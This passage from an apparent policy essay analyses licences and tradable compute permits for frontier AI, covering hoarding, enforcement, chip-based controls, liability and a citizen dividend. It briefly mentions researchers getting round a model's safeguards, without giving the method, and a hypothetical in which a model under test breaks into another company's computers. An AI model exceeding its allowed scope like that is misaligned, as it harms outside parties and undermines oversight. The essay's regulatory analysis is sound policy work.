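The two-lab example shows how this works if many small labs replace the second lab. Together they value compute as it did, so when they use y units, their last unit is worth 10 − y. The cap is still 14. If the big lab ends up with x permits, the small labs have 14 − x, and the price is x − 4. Each extra permit the big lab buys therefore raises the price by 1 on every permit it buys. If it received a permits at the start, it does best where

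2(10 − x) = (x − 4) + (x − a)

The left side is what its last unit of compute is worth. For a buyer, the right side is the price of one more permit plus the extra it must pay for the other permits it buys. For a seller, it is that price minus what it gains on the permits it sells. The solution is x = 6 + a/4.

| Big lab's situation | Permits at the start | Permits after trading | Left for the small labs | Price |
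|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must buy all its permits | 0 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Starts with the competitive amount | 8 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Starts with every permit | 14 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Gains 4 for each permit rivals lack | 8 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Gains 12 for each permit rivals lack | 8 | 12, with 2 unused | 2 | 8 |

In the first row the big lab buys too little, to keep the price down, and in the third it sells too little, to keep the price up. It has a reason to influence the price unless it starts with the 8 permits it would use in a competitive market. This is Hahn's main result, and it means a regulator can't treat the first allocation as purely a question of fairness when one developer is very large.

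The firm in Hahn's model wants a better deal on its permits and has no interest in harming its rivals. According to *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009), the motive for shutting rivals out comes from a later paper by Walter Misiolek and Harold Elder (1989). If the big lab and the small ones compete for the same customers, each permit it keeps from them also brings it business. The last two rows add this motive. When a permit withheld from rivals is worth 12 to the big lab, it buys permits and leaves some unused. Total compute falls from 14 to 12, which a safety regulator might welcome. But the big lab's own compute rises from 8 to 10, which may matter more if the largest model is the most dangerous.

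Such behaviour could be hard to detect. In a numerical example by Montero, a firm with market power over both permits and the final product raises both prices, yet the number of permits traded is the same as it would be if the product market were competitive.

Evidence from permit markets is fairly reassuring. Four firms received 43% of the American sulphur permits for 1995–99, but Montero reports that total emissions through 2003 stayed close to what a competitive market would have produced. The evidence from Southern California's market in nitrogen oxide permits is less clear. Power companies there used high permit prices in 2000 and 2001 to justify charging more for electricity, though they didn't need a large share of the permits to do so. Both markets had more participants than a market for frontier AI would have.

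Letting developers save permits for later years would help a large seller much more than a large buyer. In a simulation that Montero describes, a firm that starts with the entire stock of saved permits raises the opening price by 55% and the total cost of compliance by 28%. A large buyer that starts with none lowers the opening price by less than 5%, because other firms know it will have to buy more later and wait for a higher price. Giving leading developers a generous supply of free permits that never expire would therefore be especially risky.

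As a remedy, Hahn (1981) suggested in his doctoral thesis that the state give each firm perhaps 80–90% of the permits it was likely to need and auction the rest. Every firm would then be a buyer, and he thought that in a well-designed auction even a firm with 40% of the market would struggle to influence the price. The regulator would still have to estimate how many permits each developer needed.

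### Taxi medallions and the transitional gains trap

New York has limited the number of its yellow taxis since 1937, and each needs a transferable medallion. According to the Robert Schalkenbach Foundation, the city earned no revenue from medallions for six decades, while their owners kept the profit from resale. *The unintended consequences of Uber*, a column in the Troy Messenger, puts the highest medallion price at $1.2 million.

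Then Uber and similar companies brought in thousands of cars under a different kind of licence. By 2018 medallions were selling for less than $200,000. Living Economics, a teaching site, says the market nearly collapsed and lenders foreclosed on many loans that exceeded the value of the medallion. The New York Times found in a 2019 investigation that more than 950 medallion owners had filed for bankruptcy, and it blamed reckless lending as well as the new competition. A drivers' union later put the average debt of owner-drivers at about $550,000. In 2021, after some drivers went on hunger strike, the city agreed to guarantee drivers' loans if the main lender reduced them to $170,000 each.

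*The Transitional Gains Trap* (Tullock, 1975) explains why people who buy into such a scheme gain so little from it. Suppose an AI licence brings its holder $1 billion a year in licence rent, and investors expect a 10% return. The licence will sell for about $10 billion. A company that received it free gains $10 billion, but a company that buys it earns only the ordinary 10% on its money. If the state then issues more licences and the rent falls to $400 million a year, the licence's value falls to $4 billion and the buyer loses $6 billion. If the buyer had borrowed $8 billion of the purchase price, it would owe twice what the licence was worth.

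Someone who buys a licence will fight to keep the restriction, even though it brings them no extra profit. Kay's *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* makes the same point about British drivers who had invested up to £50,000 in a licence. They were no better off than if the limit had never existed, and their passengers were worse off. New York's medallion owners sued to stop a new class of green taxis for the outer boroughs, and lost in 2013.

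A regulator that wanted a tight cap on AI might find such owners useful, because they would oppose new permits that reduced the value of their own. But they would also oppose attempts to revoke permits for safety reasons. And if better algorithms let unlicensed companies build competitive small models, permit holders would have the same reason as the medallion owners to ask the state to restrict those models, whether or not they were dangerous.

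The policy researcher Séb Krier objected that Plan A would create "state-administered scarcity rents". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the plan would significantly reduce the AI companies' profits. Selling permits to the highest bidder should pass most of the expected rent to the state. But every buyer would have paid full price from the first day, and would still lose money if the government later relaxed the cap.

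The blog post *No transitional gains traps?* (2012) agrees with the economist Don Wittman that the trap is a bit of a puzzle. If the public loses more from a restriction than the holders would lose from its removal, the public could buy them out and still gain. To pay for such a buyout of taxi licences, Living Economics suggests that the city issue new licences for an annual fee and use the money to retire the permanent ones. An AI regulator could avoid much of the problem by never issuing permanent licences.

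### What fishing quotas achieved

Tradable fishing quotas are the best evidence that giving each participant a secure share of a fixed total can end a race. Under an ordinary fleet-wide limit, fishers hurry to catch fish before others do. A quota gives its holder a share of the season's catch that no one else can take. Nowlis explains that fishers can then wait for good prices and safer weather, and that the more productive ones can buy out the less productive.

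*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compared 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003, of which 121 had tradable quotas by the end of the period. It counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch was less than 10% of its highest on record. In 2003, fisheries with tradable quotas were about half as likely to be collapsed as the rest.

Governments may have introduced quotas mostly where fisheries were already in better condition. In a simple comparison, quotas appeared to lower the probability of collapse by 13.7 percentage points. When the researchers matched quota fisheries with others in similar ecosystems or with similar species, the difference shrank to about 7 points, which is still large. Each further year under quotas lowered the probability by about half a point, roughly cancelling the worldwide trend towards collapse.

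These figures can't separate the effect of trading from that of the catch limit. *Design Matters* (2009), from the Pew Environment Group, calls quotas a way to allocate a limit and says that the limit itself, set by scientists, is critical for sustainability. Costello, Lynham and colleagues returned to the subject in *Economic Incentives and Global Fisheries Sustainability* (2010), which acknowledges that later studies had both reinforced and challenged the finding.

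Quotas also concentrated the industry in some places. In a 1995 study of Iceland's cod fishery, Gísli Pálsson and Agnar Helgason found that the largest companies, those with more than 1% of the quota each, had increased their combined share from a little over a quarter in 1984 to about half ten years later. Iceland had few limits at the time on how much quota one company could own. Alaska's halibut fishery limited each company to between 0.5% and 1.5% of the quota, depending on the area, so no single company could dominate. The number of boats there still fell by more than half in ten years, but this may simply mean less waste, because the old fleet had caught its whole year's halibut in two or three days.

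Fisheries differ from AI in one important way. A quota holder benefits from protecting the fish, because its share will be worth more if the stock grows. An AI developer with a secure share of compute may feel less need to hurry, but most of the harm it could cause would still fall on other people.

### Expiry dates, holding limits and rules on use

The simplest protection against hoarding is a short expiry date. If a permit covers only this year's training runs, its holder can't use it to keep a rival out next year. But a developer that has built a data centre to last ten years will want some assurance that it can keep using it.

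Milgrom and colleagues describe the same problem with radio licences. The FCC had proposed three-year licences for a new band of spectrum, but companies said three years was too short to recoup some of their investments. The usual 10- or 15-year licence, with renewal expected, gives a company more security but lets it block newcomers for decades. In 2018 the FCC chose renewable 10-year licences for the band.

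A holding limit sets the largest share of permits that one company may own. If no developer could hold more than 20%, there would have to be at least five holders, counting companies under common control as one. That may be about as many as the American frontier industry could support. From 1994 until the start of 2003, the FCC capped how much mobile spectrum one company could hold in an area. When the cap ended there were six national carriers, and mergers reduced them to four within three years. Ending the cap probably made the mergers easier, though the companies had other reasons to merge.

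Spectrum regulators also make holders use their licences or lose them. This would be a bad rule for AI, because a developer that had postponed a training run to finish its safety tests would have to start training anyway or give up its permits.

### A licence that is always for sale

A self-assessed licence makes hoarding expensive but does not cap it. The holder declares what its licence is worth, pays a percentage of that value as an annual fee, and must sell to anyone who offers the declared price. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl proposed this for most kinds of property in their 2018 book *Radical Markets*, with a fee of around 7%. Milgrom and colleagues suggest 10–20% for radio licences.

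Suppose a licence is worth $10 billion to a developer, which declares that value and pays an annual fee of 7%, or $700 million. If it declared $15 billion to discourage buyers, the fee would rise to $1.05 billion. If it declared $6 billion, it would save $280 million a year but might have to sell the licence for $4 billion less than it is worth to the developer.

The right fee depends on how likely a sale is. If V is the licence's true value to the holder, P is the declared price, D(P) is the chance that a buyer appears within the year, and t is the fee, the holder's expected gain over the year is

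D(P) × (P − V) − tP

When the fee equals the chance of a sale at the true value, the holder does best by declaring that value. Suppose the licence is worth $10 billion to the holder, there is a 7% chance each year that someone would pay that much, and this chance falls by two percentage points for each extra billion:

| Annual fee | Declared price | Chance of a sale in the year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $11.75 billion | 3.5% |
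| 7% | $10 billion | 7% |
| 15% | $8 billion | 11% |

A holder that pays no fee asks for more than the licence is worth to it, so some worthwhile sales don't happen. If the fee is too high, the holder asks for less than that and sometimes loses the licence to a buyer who values it less.

The fee also makes the transitional gains trap less severe, because a holder that paid less for its licence has less to lose if the state loosens the scheme. Suppose a licence brings in $1.7 billion a year and buyers require a 10% return. It would sell for $17 billion without the fee, but for only $10 billion with a 7% annual fee, since $700 million of the income would go to the state and $1 billion would be left for the holder. However, the fee discourages investment, because anything that makes the licence $1 billion more valuable also costs the holder another $70 million a year. Weyl and Zhang (2021) accept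 this drawback in *Depreciating Licenses* and argue that their design still balances investment against reallocation better than existing licences do.

### Vetting the buyer in a compulsory sale

A developer that must sell to anyone might have to sell to a careless company, one that works for a hostile government, or its main competitor. If closing a rival's programme is worth $15 billion to a company and the rival has valued its licence at $10 billion, the company can buy the licence and shelve it. It would then have to pay the annual fee and keep the licence on sale itself, which makes shelving expensive, but a very rich company might think it worth the money. So a self-assessed licence would still need a holding limit.

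The regulator could restrict sales to developers it had already approved. But with fewer possible buyers, a holder that declares a low value is less likely to have to sell. If vetting halved the chance of a sale at every price, the developer in the example would declare $8.25 billion instead of $10 billion. The regulator could restore an honest declaration by halving the fee to 3.5%, but it would have to know how much vetting had reduced the chance of a sale, and with only five to ten frontier developers it would mostly be guessing.

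Vetting each buyer only after it has made an offer would be slower. The developer would keep running its model for months while expecting to lose its licence, and would have little reason to spend money on safeguards.

The "foothold auction" from Milgrom and colleagues looks more suitable, although they designed it for a different purpose. The regulator would auction each licence again every three years and give the present holder a large credit. If the winning bid is $10 billion, a holder that is outbid receives $7 billion, and one that wins pays $3 billion. The regulator would know each auction date in advance, so it could examine every bidder beforehand. Licences would change hands less readily than under continuous sale, but that is a reasonable trade-off for knowing who the buyers are.

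Either design would work much better for compute permits than for a licence to run a particular model. Approved developers can exchange units of compute without handing over anything dangerous, but a licence for one model is of little use to a buyer that doesn't have the model. If the law required the weights to be transferred with the licence, a developer would have to give a potentially dangerous system to whoever paid the declared price. If the developer kept the weights, it could no longer lawfully run the model, and somebody would have to make sure that it didn't.

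## Detecting breaches and revoking the licence

A developer with a licence worth billions of dollars has something to lose if the state revokes it, whether or not the law lets the developer sell it. But the threat of revocation works only if officials can detect breaches and are willing to act on them.

### What a valuable licence deters

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) how a firm can have reason to keep promises that no court enforces. A garage could fit old parts, charge for new ones and keep the difference. It won't do so if it earns enough on honest repairs, because customers who find out will go elsewhere and the garage will lose that income for good. Customers therefore have to pay somewhat more than a repair costs the garage, or it would have nothing to lose by cheating.

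Under a licence, the state does the punishing. A developer complies if

p × V > S

where p is the chance that the regulator catches it and takes the licence away, V is the value of the licence, and S is what the developer saves by cheating.

Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year in licence rent. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth $20 billion today. If cheating carries a 20% chance of losing the licence, the developer expects to lose $4 billion by cheating, so it will obey any rule that costs less than that to follow.

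But suppose the company that wins the race will collect $200 billion, and cutting corners raises a developer's chance of winning by five percentage points. Cutting corners is then worth $10 billion to the developer, and the threat of losing the licence no longer deters it. If the chance of losing the licence is still 20%, the licence would have to be worth $50 billion to deter the developer.

This assumes that a developer without a licence can still win the prize. If it can't, a leading developer has much more to lose. One with a 25% chance of winning expects $70 billion if it complies: $20 billion from the licence and a quarter of the prize. If it cheats, it has an 80% chance of keeping its licence and, if it does, a 30% chance of winning, so it expects $64 billion. A developer that starts with a 5% chance expects $30 billion if it complies and $32 billion if it cheats. With these numbers,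 developers comply if they have more than a 10% chance of winning. The threat of losing the licence is weakest against developers that have fallen behind, and it deters no one if the regulator discovers breaches only after the race is over.

Some protections against hoarding also weaken the deterrent. A licence with three years left and no promise of renewal is worth about $5 billion, so a 20% chance of losing it deters only breaches that save less than $1 billion. Auctioning the licence does not weaken the deterrent, because a buyer that paid $20 billion still loses $20 billion if the licence is revoked. Debt does weaken it if the buyer has few other assets and can leave the debt to its lenders. If such a buyer borrowed $16 billion of the price, its owners have only $4 billion at risk.

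### Evidence from bank charters

Economists have tested this idea on banks, which need a charter to operate. Deposit insurance encourages a bank's owners to take risks, because they keep the profits from risky loans while the insurance fund covers much of the loss if the bank fails. A valuable charter should restrain them, because they would lose it if the bank failed.

In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley studied large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. He measured charter value by comparing the market value of a bank's assets with their value in its accounts. Banks with more valuable charters held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, whose owners would lose money if the bank failed. Keeley argued that new competition had helped cause the bank failures of the 1980s by reducing charter values. About 200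 American banks a year were failing by the end of that decade, compared with ten or fewer in a typical year between the Second World War and 1980.

The interest rates are better evidence than the correlation between charter value and capital. A high share price raises both Keeley's measure of charter value and the market value of a bank's capital, so the two would rise together even if the charter had no effect on behaviour.

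Later American studies mostly supported his conclusion. Rebecca Demsetz, Marc Saidenberg and Philip Strahan found in 1996 that banks with valuable charters held more capital and spread their lending more widely. In 2004, Jie Gan used the collapse of Texas property prices in the 1980s as a natural experiment and found that competition lowered the value of savings institutions' charters and led the institutions to take more risk.

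Other studies suggest that competition can make banks safer. Jayaratne and Strahan (1998) found that loan losses fell after American states let banks open branches freely, by about 0.3 percentage points of lending at first and 0.5 points later, because better banks took business from worse ones. Boyd, De Nicoló and Jalal (2006) studied about 2,500 American banks and banks in 134 developing countries, and found that banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail. This may be because banks with little competition charge more for loans, which pushes their borrowers into riskier projects.

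Allen Berger, Leora Klapper and Rima Turk-Ariss may have reconciled some of these results in 2009. Among 8,235 banks in 23 developed countries, those with more market power made riskier loans but were safer overall, because they also held more capital. So a valuable charter seems to make owners protect the bank, but it doesn't necessarily make each loan safer. This is only moderately encouraging for AI, because a developer might respond to a valuable licence by keeping more cash and hiring more lawyers, neither of which makes its models less dangerous.

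### Metering and inspection

A regulator can most easily detect a breach of a compute limit when the developer rents its chips, because the cloud company already meters them for billing. For example, 10,000 H100 chips working at 40% of full speed for 90 days perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is enough to require a training licence under ControlAI's scheme but not under Salvador's.

The technology to meter customers' computing exists, but there is mainly a need for a legal duty to report it. American rules from January 2026 already make sellers of some exported chips check their customers and their customers' customers, as Astral Codex Ten points out. But a bill shows how much a customer computed, not what it computed. The regulator would have to combine records from several cloud companies and know who controls each customer. Metering is also less reliable when a developer owns its data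 centres, because it would be measuring its own use.

Inspectors could visit data centres to count chips and compare electricity use with the developer's declarations, and they could start almost immediately. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips draws roughly 150 megawatts, more than the average demand of 100,000 American homes, so it is hard to hide.

It is harder to verify that a data centre ran only the programs its owner declared. Inspectors might take records from the chips and repeat a sample of the calculations to check that the results match. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that suitable monitoring equipment would take one to two years to prepare. Its author helped write Plan A and has recommended grants to organisations developing the equipment, so the estimate may be optimistic.

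### Chips that need a licence to run

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also discusses changing the design of the chips themselves. A chip could refuse to work without a renewable cryptographic licence, in roughly the following way:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and a means of recognising the regulator's digital signature.
2. The regulator signs a licence that allows that chip to perform a certain amount of computation.
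3. The chip checks the signature, counts its operations and stops, or slows down sharply, when it has used up the allowance.
4. The owner applies for another licence.

An allowance of 10^21 FLOP would last an H100 about 12 days at full speed. To revoke a developer's licence, the regulator would stop renewing the allowances, and the chips would be idle within about two weeks of continuous work. It could also renew the allowances for only half the chips, which is impossible with a licence that is either valid or not.

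Enforcing licences through the chips themselves is the least ready of the methods. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers point out that many chips already have some of the necessary security features, such as the ability to reject unauthorised software. But a licensing system would need stronger protection against owners who can physically tamper with the hardware. Chips sold earlier would lack the full design. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could also disable the whole industry or exempt a company from the rules. Plan A calls for chips that either the United States or China could halt, but Astral Codex Ten concedes that the technology might not arrive in time and that cruder switches might have to be used instead.

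Foreign buyers may also refuse such chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reports that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over claims that its H20 chips allowed location tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied the claims. A government that objects to a secret shutdown switch might accept a disclosed one under joint control if it trusted the design.

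### Finding the chips that already exist

Any of these methods would miss chips whose location nobody knows. Plan A estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. Most are in enormous data centres, and inspectors would trace the others through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer, TSMC. Both countries would then move the chips to licensed sites that the other could inspect. The plan assumes that either side might use the missing 1.5% to build a secret military AI, but calculates that gaining a decisive advantage this way would take more than ten years.

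Smuggling gives some reason for doubt. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's computing power. That implies a total of about 2 million, 1.5% of which would be 30,000. The central estimate for smuggling is 22 times that.

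The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a smuggled chip may well be in a large data centre that inspectors would find once both governments cooperated. Sales records would be of limited help in finding smuggled chips kept elsewhere. Even 30,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in just over three months at 40% of full speed. Plan A responds that frontier projects will be far larger by 2029. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty with similar controls, also treats finding existing chips as a separate problem and devotes part of an appendix to it.

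### Whether a regulator would dare revoke

Catching a developer that cheats achieves little if the regulator does not then punish it. If the regulator catches half of all cheats and revokes the licences of 40% of those it catches, a cheating developer has a 20% chance of losing its licence. If it revokes only 10%, the chance falls to 5%, and the threat of losing a $20 billion licence deters only cheating that would save the developer up to $1 billion.

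American broadcasting regulators rarely took away a station's licence. According to surveys in the *Journal of Broadcasting*, roughly 140 of the thousands of stations on the air lost their licences between 1934 and 1978, through revocation or refusal of renewal. Most were radio stations.

In 1980 the FCC refused to renew a large owner's television licences, those of RKO General in Boston, New York and Los Angeles. RKO's parent company had made improper payments, and RKO had not been candid with the commission. An appeal court upheld only the Boston decision. In 1982 Congress passed a law that protected the New York station if it moved to a state without a station of its kind, and it moved to New Jersey. RKO eventually sold the Los Angeles station to Disney and kept most of the money, more than twenty years after a rival first challenged that licence in 1965.

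Revoking a licence is also harder when there are few holders. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, stopped auditing listed companies in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice over the energy company Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost disappeared. That year prosecutors let KPMG, one of the remaining four, pay $456 million over illegal tax shelters instead of standing trial. A conviction could have left large companies with only three auditors to choose from. With five to ten frontier developers, an AI regulator might be willing to close one but very reluctant to close a second.

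The government may be a customer too. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). American intelligence agencies apparently kept relying on Anthropic's models because they were short of chips to run alternatives, but the source for this, OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of news coverage and needs confirmation. If this is right, even a government in open conflict with a developer could find the developer's models hard to replace.

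### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government took a step similar to revoking a licence, although the models involved weren't licensed. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic staff. It gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

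The bureau used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs an export licence for a particular transaction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions the letter cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, although the order applied to all foreigners. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

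The order's legal basis was doubtful. People who use Fable receive its answers but never see the model's weights or code, and the bureau had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government could reply that a foreign company might collect enough answers to train a copy. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests the House thought existing law didn't cover such access. One company sued over the order on 23 June.

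The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor, known flaws in software. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws in later tests, and that every model it tried could write the single piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but they are specific enough for others to repeat.

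The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk. He said the letter hadn't needed the review by other departments that normally precedes a decision on an export licence (S&P Global, 2026).

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Four days later it lifted the restrictions altogether, 18 days after imposing them. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required". By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt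 warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

The suspension therefore changed Anthropic's behaviour, but it is weak evidence that officials would revoke an established developer's licence. Few customers can have come to depend on Fable in three days, and they could still use older models such as Opus 4.8. Even so, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to look for tools that called the suspended models automatically. Losing every model would have disrupted businesses much more.

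The suspension showed other developers that the government was willing to act, but not what they had to do to avoid the same treatment. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't share their models voluntarily. Bove adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a company whose products officials could switch off at any time. A developer in that position has good reason to please those officials, whether or not this makes its models safer.

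### Penalties short of revocation

A smaller penalty that the regulator will certainly impose can deter more than a large one that it probably won't. Suppose the regulator catches half of all cheats, and a licence is worth $20 billion:

| Penalty | Cost to the developer | Chance of the penalty once caught | Largest saving it deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation by a determined regulator | $20 billion | 100% | $10 billion |
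| Revocation by a reluctant regulator | $20 billion | 10% | $1 billion |
| Forfeiting a $5 billion bond | $5 billion | 100% | $2.5 billion |
| Suspension for three months | $500 million in lost rent | 100% | $250 million |
| Largest repeat fine under the Illinois law | $3 million | 100% | $1.5 million |

A bond is a sum that the developer deposits in advance and loses if it breaks the rules. The regulator can keep part of it for a minor breach, and customers lose nothing. But a bond ties up money. If the developer could earn 10% elsewhere and the deposit earns 4%, a $5 billion bond costs the developer $300 million a year even if it never breaks the rules.

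Suspension looks weak in the table, which counts only money. A developer that cuts corners is usually trying to save time, and suspension takes time away. If cheating gains it two months and the regulator catches half of all cheats, a suspension of more than four months would on average take away more time than cheating gains. The regulator wouldn't need to know how much the prize was worth. The suspension would have to cover training as well as sales, though, or the developer could spend those months building its next model.

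Under a permit scheme, the regulator could punish a breach by cutting the developer's allocation for the following year. A developer caught using two units without permits might receive four fewer permits, which would slow its research without cutting off its existing customers.

AI Futures Project's *Plan A* relies on a much blunter threat, "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could put the other's data centres out of action. One critic objects that the plan doesn't explain what a country should do about a suspected breach before going that far. A country will probably ignore a small violation if punishing it would mean sacrificing its own data centres.

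The European Union doesn't require a licence, and its powers are more graduated. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, restrict access to the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission may first hold talks with the provider, and it can make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider that refuses a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

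The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. They give a developer a reason to negotiate early, but they affect only its access to the European market, so a developer that withdrew a model from Europe could continue to use it elsewhere.

### A developer with no licence to lose

Suppose a developer is testing its model's hacking ability when the model breaks into another company's computers. The victim could sue, and prosecutors might investigate. But if the developer needs no licence, it decides when to resume such tests, and no outsider has to agree first that the problem is solved.

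An export order like the one against Fable would do little here, because it restricts foreigners' access to a model, so the developer's American staff could keep testing. A licensing body could suspend the developer's permission to run such tests and decide when to restore it.

A licence could also make breaches harder to discover, because a company that might lose $20 billion if its model is linked to a break-in has less reason to look for the link. American aviation has partly solved this problem. Pilots who report their own unintentional violations within ten days usually escape a penalty, and the authorities learn about mistakes they would otherwise have missed. An AI regulator could likewise reduce penalties for companies that report breaches promptly and reserve revocation for those that conceal them.

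### Liability and insurance

Liability requires no inspectors, because victims bring the cases themselves. But it deters developers too little when they cannot pay the full damages, as Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion, and its model has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. A precaution that halved that chance would be worth $5 billion a year to society. Under liability alone, the developer can't lose more than its $50 billion, so the precaution is worth only $250 million a year to it, and it would refuse to spend $300 million. Now suppose a regulator requires the precaution and has a 20% chance of catching the developer without it and revoking its $20 billion licence. That threat could make the developer spend up to $4 billion. The regulator can also act before the disaster, while the developer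 still has something to lose. A private certifier's threat to withdraw protection from lawsuits has the same weakness as liability, because the protection is worth little more than the developer could ever pay.

Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk, so developers would pay while they still could. This would work only for dangers that cause smaller harms first, and juries would have to estimate the cost of a disaster that hadn't happened.

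Compulsory insurance makes the developer pay for risk in advance. If an insurer covers $50 billion of damage and thinks the annual risk is 1%, it will charge at least $500 million a year. A precaution that halves the risk should cut the premium by about $250 million. A developer with almost no assets then has the same reason to be careful as a rich one, and the insurer has a reason to inspect both. But the insurer covers only what it can afford to pay, so if an accident could cause $1 trillion of damage, the other $950 billion doesn't affect the premium.

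Insurers may not want this business. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and two other insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. If the law required insurance that nobody would sell, it would ban the activity, and insurers would in effect decide who got a licence. Trout's government-run scheme is meant to avoid this.

Evidence from oil and gas producers in Texas suggests that making firms pay in advance can work. Small producers could once go bankrupt and leave polluting wells for the state to clean up. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring all producers to post a bond or buy equivalent cover. Judson Boomhower found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) that many small producers then left the industry and environmental damage fell sharply, while production fell by about 5% on average among the smallest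 80% of firms. Frontier AI developers are far richer than those producers, but the worst harm they could cause is greater by an even wider margin, so a bond they could afford would cover a much smaller share of it.

Revocation also doesn't compensate the victims. If the state cancels a bankrupt developer's licence worth $20 billion, the victims lose an asset they could have claimed. Where the number of licences is limited, the state could instead take the licence, auction it to a developer that meets its safety conditions and give the victims the proceeds.

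## Revenue, voice and control for the public

The state could also sell licences in ordinary times and share the proceeds among everyone who bears the risk. The public may want more than money, such as a say in the conditions that developers must meet and licences that expire on a fixed date unless renewed.

### Plan A's dividend

The AI Futures Project's Plan A offers the public more money than any other scheme. The US government would pay out most of its income from compute and robot permits as a "Citizen's Dividend" to every American adult. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, which quotes the scenario, gives payments of $45,000 a person in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040. Adults outside the United States and China, about 4 billion people, would receive an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. (Astral Codex Ten has the dividend starting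 at $25,000 in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035, perhaps because its author worked from another draft.)

The 2032 payment fits the scenario's permit prices. The United States has about 270 million adults, so $45,000 each comes to about $12 trillion. That is three quarters of what the robot permits would bring in if companies paid the full $200,000 for each every year.

To fund the later payments, permit fees would have to take a rapidly rising share of national income. The dividend would grow about 22-fold between 2032 and 2035, while an economy growing by 85% a year, the rate that Rodriguez and Cox report, would grow only about sixfold. Astral Codex Ten explains that the government would peg the dividend to compute, which grows faster than the rest of the economy in the scenario.

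thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the economic projections too optimistic but not crazy, and thinks the plan could survive much slower growth. The dividend might not. If permits sold for a tenth of the expected price, the first payment would be $4,500, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 in the scenario.

People who live on permit fees also have a financial interest in the size of the cap. In the two-lab example, an auction of all the permits would raise the following amounts:

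| Cap | Permit price | Revenue | When this is the right cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 2 | 34 | Each unit does expected harm of 2 |
| 14 | 4 | 56 | Each unit does expected harm of 4 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 67 | Each unit does expected harm of 6.7 |
| 8 | 8 | 64 | Each unit does expected harm of 8 |

A cap of 10 raises the most revenue. If compute is fairly harmless and the right cap is 17, the treasury could nearly double its income by lowering the cap to 10. If compute is very harmful and the right cap is 8, the treasury would gain a little by raising it to 10. Whoever spends the money should therefore probably not set the cap.

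### Income without ownership

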